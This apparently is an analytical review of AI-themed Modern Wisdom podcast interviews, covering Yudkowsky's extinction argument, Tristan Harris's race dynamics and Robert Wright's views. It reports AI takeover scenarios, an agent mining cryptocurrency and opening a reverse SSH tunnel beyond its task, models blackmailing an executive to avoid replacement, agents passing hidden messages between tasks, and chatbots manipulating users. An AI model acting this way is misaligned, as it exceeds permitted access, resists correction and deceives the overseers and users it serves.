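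Bostrom began by describing three tasks for people: to align AI with their intentions, to stop one another from using it for war or oppression, and to treat digital minds decently if such minds can be harmed. On the third, he thinks an AI system might deserve moral consideration even if it isn't conscious, and suggests easy precautions, such as saving advanced systems to disk instead of deleting them. He also advises developers not to train a system to deny that it has any moral status, because its statements on the subject would then be useless as evidence.

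Bostrom then supposed that people had solved all the practical problems. Machines would do the paid work, so nobody would need a job. Many hobbies would lose their point too, because a machine could do them better or a drug could supply the same pleasure without the effort. People could even use advanced technology to remove boredom from their brains. Bostrom asks what would still be worth doing. His answers include pleasure, especially from appreciating beauty or truth, and games, in which people choose a goal and accept limits on how they may reach it, as golfers do when they use clubs instead of carrying the ball to the hole. He also thinks religion might matter more once people had fewer distractions.

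Even this world would have shortages. Civilisation could spread through space no faster than light, so the volume within its reach would grow with the cube of time. Between the 1,000th and the 2,000th year of expansion, that volume would increase eightfold, while a population that doubled every century would increase 1,024-fold. Unless people limited the number of new beings, each being would have less and less.

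These questions suit Williamson, whose audience comes to him for advice on purpose and self-improvement. They also take for granted the part that Christian, Russell and Miller consider hardest. Recall's summary doesn't separate Williamson's questions from Bostrom's answers, so it's impossible to tell who steered the conversation towards utopia. It also doesn't mention who would own the machines. If a few companies or governments did, everyone else would lose their wages with no guarantee of a share in the wealth.

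Bostrom thought the AI safety field now needed talented people more than money, and warned that some alignment research might also make AI more capable. He saw language models as a possible foundation for superintelligence, perhaps with external memory and a loop that let them act on their own. By 2026 the leading models routinely worked this way. He considered a permanent ban on AI unlikely and undesirable, but wanted the leading laboratories to be able to pause together in the final stages. He also thought people's views on AI tended to reflect their personalities more than the evidence, and that some people were competing to be the most hardcore.

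## The AI interviews of 2025 and 2026

The next *Modern Wisdom* interview that was clearly about AI came more than a year after Bostrom's. It was with Dwarkesh Patel (#979), an American podcaster who interviews AI researchers at length on his own show. Judging by its number, the episode came out around 11 August 2025. He and Williamson discussed AI safety, competition with China, jobs, and why language models seemed so uncreative.

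Patel has put that last question to several of his own guests. A person who had memorised as much as a language model would surely make discoveries by noticing when a symptom in one medical paper matched a chemical in another. The models of the time seemed to make hardly any. A sceptic could conclude that they lacked something essential to intelligence, while someone worried about AI could conclude that they had one gap, which engineers would soon fill. By the end of 2026, it was no longer true that the leading models made hardly any discoveries.

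### Yudkowsky's case for stopping

Eliezer Yudkowsky appeared eleven weeks later, on 25 October 2025, in a 97-minute episode (#1011). He is a self-taught researcher who has written about the dangers of superintelligence for more than 20 years, and he founded LessWrong, a forum where much of the AI safety movement took shape. He and Nate Soares had just published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Sam Harris had already interviewed them both on 16 September (*Can We Survive AI?*, 2025), so this time Williamson was not ahead of other general interviewers.

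The episode's title, *Why Superhuman AI Would Kill Us All*, states Yudkowsky's conclusion as fact. Williamson chooses his YouTube titles to attract viewers, so this one is poor evidence that he agrees.

Yudkowsky's argument begins with the claim that companies grow AI rather than program it. A language model consists of billions of numbers. During training, a procedure called gradient descent compares the model's output with the output its makers wanted, then slightly adjusts each number in the direction that would have reduced the error. After enough repetitions the model works, but nobody wrote the rules it follows or can read most of them. One LessWrong reader remembered him comparing the companies to people who build farm equipment and leave the crops to grow.

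Yudkowsky next argued that the makers don't choose the system's goals. Training rewards behaviour, and many different goals could produce the same behaviour during training. He pointed to chatbots that had drawn users into delusions as a sign of trouble. If a friend told such a user to get some sleep, the chatbot would explain why the user should ignore the friend. Yudkowsky compared this to a thermostat holding a room at one temperature, but conceded that nobody knows whether the chatbot has a real preference.

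That is a large concession, because a chatbot that has learned to agree with its user would make the same arguments without having any goal beyond the next reply. The example is good evidence that companies get behaviour they didn't intend, but much weaker evidence that their systems have lasting goals and would pursue them against resistance.

Yudkowsky used to believe that a sufficiently intelligent machine would work out the right thing to do and do it. According to Spoken Goods' *Why Superhuman AI Would Kill Us All* (2025), a timed summary of the interview, he now thinks that no law of computation connects intelligence with kindness. He also thinks a superintelligence would not let people correct its goals later, just as a person would refuse a pill that made them want something they now find repellent.

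He then turned to what such a machine could do, asking Williamson's audience to imagine Aztecs watching the approach of a ship they couldn't have built. They might count the warriors it could carry but would have no reason to predict guns. Yudkowsky's point is that the weaker side can't list the stronger side's weapons in advance. It can predict some of the stronger side's advantages, such as speed. A machine that thought 1,000 times as fast as a person would do almost three years of a person's thinking every day.

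He expects a superintelligence to build its own infrastructure, because people could switch it off as long as it ran in human data centres. Grass is already solar-powered machinery that can copy itself. If every artificial factory copied itself once a month, one would become more than a billion in 30 months.

People could die as a side effect of this growth if waste heat made the planet too hot or the machines blocked the sunlight. The AI might also burn living things for energy or use their atoms for building. Or it might kill people to stop them from firing nuclear weapons or making a rival superintelligence. The AI could do any of this without hating people. Most people wish orangutans well, Yudkowsky said, "but we've got to have our palm oil plantations."

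The argument depends most on his claim that there would be no second attempt. Early aviators crashed and others learned from the wreckage, whereas a failed superintelligence would leave nobody to learn. He thinks researchers could solve alignment if they had unlimited retries, but they don't, and the systems are improving much faster than the methods for controlling them.

Someone who expects AI to become dangerous gradually will find this unconvincing, since weaker systems would fail first and people could practise on those. Yudkowsky answers that a machine will behave well as long as people can switch it off, so its good behaviour is little evidence of what it would do once they couldn't. This is a serious reply, but it assumes the machine already has goals worth hiding, which the chatbot example doesn't establish.

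Yudkowsky won't predict when any of this might happen, though he finds the AI companies' estimates of two or three years plausible. He wants an international treaty to stop AI from becoming more capable, and voters to press their representatives for one. He cites nuclear war as a precedent, because many people considered it inevitable. He argues that the world avoided it largely because the leaders who could have started it knew they would die too.

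But those leaders had seen what happened to Hiroshima. They also kept their weapons, while Yudkowsky is asking governments to give up a profitable technology before it has caused a comparable disaster. A leader who knows that superintelligence would be fatal may still believe that the next, slightly better model won't be.

The order of topics suggests that Williamson, or Yudkowsky on his behalf, raised most of the objections a newcomer would think of, including why a machine would have motives, whether a smarter one would be nicer, and why many experts are less worried. Yudkowsky answered the last partly by talking about money. He said the makers of leaded petrol and cigarettes did enormous harm for modest profits after first convincing themselves that they were doing none. That may explain why AI executives are calm, but many calm academics have no such financial stake. Yudkowsky did say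 that the motives of the people building AI are a separate matter from whether it will kill everyone.

In the last few minutes they discussed whether he might be wrong. He said the future was generally hard to predict, but was firm that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. "I'd love to be wrong," he said, and explained that he had arranged his affairs so that he could admit it without losing his livelihood. This answers the suspicion that he can't afford to change his mind, but leaves open what evidence would change it, which would have made a good final question.

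Opinion was mixed in a very short thread on LessWrong. In *Foyle's Shortform*, Foyle wrote that the interview had the best explanation of the dangers he had ever seen Yudkowsky give, and he praised Williamson for keeping Yudkowsky on track. Another reader didn't think the whole interview was worth the time and asked for the highlights, and someone replied with quotations that an AI had extracted. A third pointed out that most of the analogies came from the book. These readers already knew the argument, so their reactions are weak evidence of how it sounded to people who had come for dating advice.

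### Tristan Harris and the race

Tristan Harris, a former design ethicist at Google, is best known for *The Social Dilemma*, a documentary about the harm social media does. He now runs the Center for Humane Technology, a non-profit. His interview (#1079) came out on 2 April 2026 and lasted 128 minutes. He recorded it in Austin during the South by Southwest festival, where he was promoting another documentary, *The AI Doc*.

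Harris agrees with Yudkowsky that companies are growing systems they don't understand, but he mostly blames competition. He argues that a company that slows down loses users, investors and influence over policy to one that doesn't, so even a company that cares about safety has to hurry. Shortform's *AI Expert Warns* attributes this "arms race" argument to him.

Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two companies each gain three points if both are careful and two if both race. If only one races, it gains four and the other gains one. Each company scores higher by racing, whatever the other does, yet both end up with two points instead of three. A two-point penalty for racing would make being careful the better choice for each. Harris therefore asks for laws and international limits, and puts little faith in any one company's conscience.

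Harris also thinks that AI could ruin people's lives even if it does what it is told. Some governments funded by oil neglect their citizens because their revenue no longer comes from citizens' work. Harris thinks revenue from data centres could have the same effect, which he calls the "intelligence curse", a term from an essay by Luke Drago. Bosses, generals and presidents would gradually hand over decisions to machines that did the job better, until people had no economic value or political power.

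When Williamson asked who would buy the products if nobody had an income, Harris said he didn't know. This weakens his argument but doesn't refute it, since the owners of the machines could keep buying from one another. Harris himself raised a better objection. Norway has shared its oil proceeds through a national fund, so a government that is already answerable to its people can escape the resource curse.

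Harris said that an Alibaba study "just last week" had described AI systems that broke out and mined cryptocurrency without instructions. The event was real, but the Alibaba researchers' paper dates from 2025, so it was at least two months old when he spoke. According to *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026), Alibaba's agent, ROME, diverted computer chips to mining and opened a reverse SSH tunnel, a connection from inside a protected network that lets an outside machine send commands back in. Its task authorised neither action. Harris also suggested that the agent wanted resources so that it could go on helping. The passage he read aloud describes the mining as a side effect of training the agent to use tools and doesn't mention any such plan.

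Harris was less precise about Anthropic's blackmail experiment. Anthropic had put models in charge of a fictional company's email, where they learned that an executive planned to replace them and was having an affair. Harris said that all the other models blackmailed the executive between 79% and 96% of the time. Those rates are for the five models that Anthropic highlighted. It tested 16, and some blackmailed him far less often. Anthropic had also deliberately designed the scenario to leave the models few alternatives. Harris also guessed that customer service made up 90% of the Philippine economy, adding that he didn't know the number. Williamson didn't question the guess, though the true share is closer to 10%.

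Harris cited an estimate by Stuart Russell, Williamson's guest in 2021, that 2,000 times as much money goes into making AI powerful as into making it safe. He compared this to making a car 2,000 times faster without steering. The ratio depends heavily on what counts as safety. For example, teaching a chatbot to follow instructions makes it both easier to control and easier to sell, so spending on it could count toward either total.

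Williamson did better on the politics than on the numbers. StationLM's *AI Expert Warns* (2026), a transcript of the interview, doesn't label the speakers, but Harris's replies make several of Williamson's questions easy to identify. In one, Williamson asked how anyone would know that a country that had signed a moratorium wasn't carrying on in secret. Harris answered that training a leading model takes large clusters of advanced chips, which inspectors could monitor much as they monitor nuclear material. But Williamson had already pointed out that the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained a model with much less computing power, and that a machine the size of the studio might one day be enough. Harris accepted that the requirement might change. This was probably the best objection of the interview, because Harris's system of inspection would stop working if training no longer required large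 clusters.

Williamson also defended the investor Peter Thiel, whom Harris had criticised for hesitating when a journalist asked whether the human race should survive. Williamson remembered the context as more flattering, but after they played the clip, he admitted he might have misremembered it.

### Robert Wright and the earthquake

The next guest on the subject was Robert Wright, a journalist known for *The Moral Animal*, a book on evolutionary psychology. His episode (#1122) lasts a little over 80 minutes and probably came out on 11 July 2026, since #1124 followed on the 16th. Wright was promoting *The God Test*, which argues that AI is a threshold on the scale of the whole history of life. Rozenshtein and Wright (2026) had discussed this argument in *Scaling Laws* in June.

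A LessWrong reader had been pleased that Yudkowsky didn't mention evolution in his interview, since it had been one of his favourite comparisons for years. Wright made that comparison central to his own interview. Natural selection and training both keep whatever works. Image-recognition systems develop components that detect edges, as animal brains did, though no engineer put them there. The likeness is limited because engineers choose what training rewards, whereas nobody chose what evolution favoured. But it supports Yudkowsky's worry that AI systems could end up with goals that differ from what they were trained for, as people invented contraception even though evolution favoured having children.

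Wright told Williamson that his research had made him take the extinction scenarios more seriously. He is more confident that AI will cause an "earthquake" short of extinction. *Robert Wright sees an ‘earthquake’ coming from AI* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes him as expecting it to be "cultural, political, personal, family, psychological". He expects people to lose jobs, worry about what chatbots are doing to their children, and perhaps lose the satisfaction of working hard at something difficult. He still does most of his own writing to keep that satisfaction.

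Wright's remedy is a "moral upgrade", by which he chiefly means cognitive empathy, the ability to see how a situation looks to someone else, whether or not you like them. If Americans and Chinese understood each other's fears better, he argues, their governments could trust each other enough to slow down. The two countries' rivalry is the usual reason for not slowing down, so he is trying to remove the obstacle that blocks most other proposals. But changes in how nations see each other usually take decades, and Wright himself says that AI tools now help to build their successors.

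Wright ended with some hope, citing Edward Fredkin, a computer scientist who had called for international cooperation on AI as early as the 1980s. Fredkin thought a superintelligence might treat people with indifference, as people treat ants. Wright finds it plausible that such a machine would leave people alone if they didn't get in its way. Yudkowsky's example of orangutans shows the difficulty with this, because orangutans don't get in people's way on purpose but live on land that people want.

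The audio version is titled *Is AI The Next Stage Of Human Evolution?*. The YouTube version is titled *Why The AI Doomers Might Be Right*, which is also the title Summify's summary uses. Wright says something close to that, but the YouTube title emphasizes a fear he is less sure of than the one he came to talk about.

### The missing sceptic

None of these guests came to argue that people exaggerate the danger. Cal Newport, a computer scientist and writer on concentration, came closest. He appeared a couple of weeks before Harris's recording and has been sceptical elsewhere about how quickly AI will improve, but Williamson described their conversation as being about productivity, attention and AI.

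The sceptics' case has mostly reached the audience through questions. Someone, presumably Williamson, remarked to Wright that the pioneering AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton fears AI while his colleague Yann LeCun doesn't, and asked which was right about the future. LeCun has argued that a system can't learn how the world works from text alone. He also thinks that the wish to dominate comes from humanity's evolution as a social species, not from intelligence. He expects engineers to give machines safe objectives and improve them by trial and error, as they did with jet engines. If he is right about trial and error, people do get retries, and Yudkowsky's argument fails at its most important step.

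Williamson raised a different doubt with Harris, suggesting that language models seemed to be levelling off and might need a new design to match human abilities. Harris replied that the psychologist Gary Marcus had a point about their unreliability, but that the models already wrote 90% of the code at Anthropic. Progress since then has favoured Harris, though it has done less to weaken LeCun's argument about a capable machine's motives. Interviewing LeCun would have tested Yudkowsky's claims harder than interviewing another guest worried about AI.

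In the summer of 2026, AI agents broke into outside companies' systems during tests. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* also describes OpenAI agents that used a software library meant for downloads to pass messages between separate tasks. Wright's interview predates the disclosure of these incidents, and no known *Modern Wisdom* episode is devoted to them.

At least eight episodes have been mainly about AI: those with Christian, Russell, Miller, Bostrom, Patel, Yudkowsky, Harris and Wright. The show had reached #1166 by 22 October 2026, so these eight make up about 0.7% of the total. Four of them are among the last 188 episodes, a share of about 2%, compared with 0.4% of earlier episodes. Part of the increase may be because recent episodes are easier to find.

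The eight are a minimum, since an interview on another subject can spend half an hour on AI. Bernie Sanders, for example, discussed AI's effects on society two days before Yudkowsky's episode came out. Titles can also overstate how much an episode is about AI. An episode on who will survive the AI era (#1105), covered in Podcast Insider's *Rabbit Hole*, has the answer "cats, mostly" in its title and begins with a chat about WhatsApp. Of the 30 episodes Williamson published between 4 September and 10 November 2025, only Yudkowsky's was mainly about AI.

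### What Williamson thinks

Williamson told Harris that he had been interested in AI safety since 2017 or 2018, in large part because of Harris. He had listened to *Superintelligence* in 2017, because reading it "would have been a little bit more difficult for me". By this account, his interest began at about the time he started the podcast, or just before, and well before Ord's book.

He worries most about incentives. Users enjoy AI, companies earn money from it and countries are afraid of falling behind, so he expects any restraint to come from a level above all three. He said Anthropic, which presents itself as the careful company, has the same incentives as everyone else, and that its talk of safety is "window dressing on the top of a burning house". He is also wary of such restraint, because governments that gain emergency powers almost never give them back.

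Williamson suspects that science fiction has made real warnings easier to dismiss. He also asked Harris whether AI was an unusual existential risk because life might keep improving until it "falls off a cliff". He may have got this idea from Yudkowsky, who in October had described to him people dancing through a field of daisies towards a cliff.

In these remarks, Williamson neither predicts that AI will kill everyone nor gives odds. He told Harris that few people find AI bad for them in the way scrolling is, and that he needs ChatGPT on his phone. He closed the interview with "You're terrifying, but I'm glad that you're in the world". The following month, under "things I've learned" in his newsletter, *3MM*, he described AI as "Sometimes maybe good, sometimes maybe shit", a line made famous by the Italian football manager Gennaro Gattuso.

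Williamson also has a financial interest in the subject. "OpenAI is a partner on this show," he said late in the conversation with Harris, and he mentioned two brief calls with its chief executive, Sam Altman. VoiceRank lists an advert for ChatGPT in the notes to Wright's episode. The partnership hasn't kept OpenAI's critics off the show, and Harris attacked the company at length. But it gives listeners a reason to notice whether Williamson is as blunt about OpenAI by name as he was about Anthropic, its closest rival.
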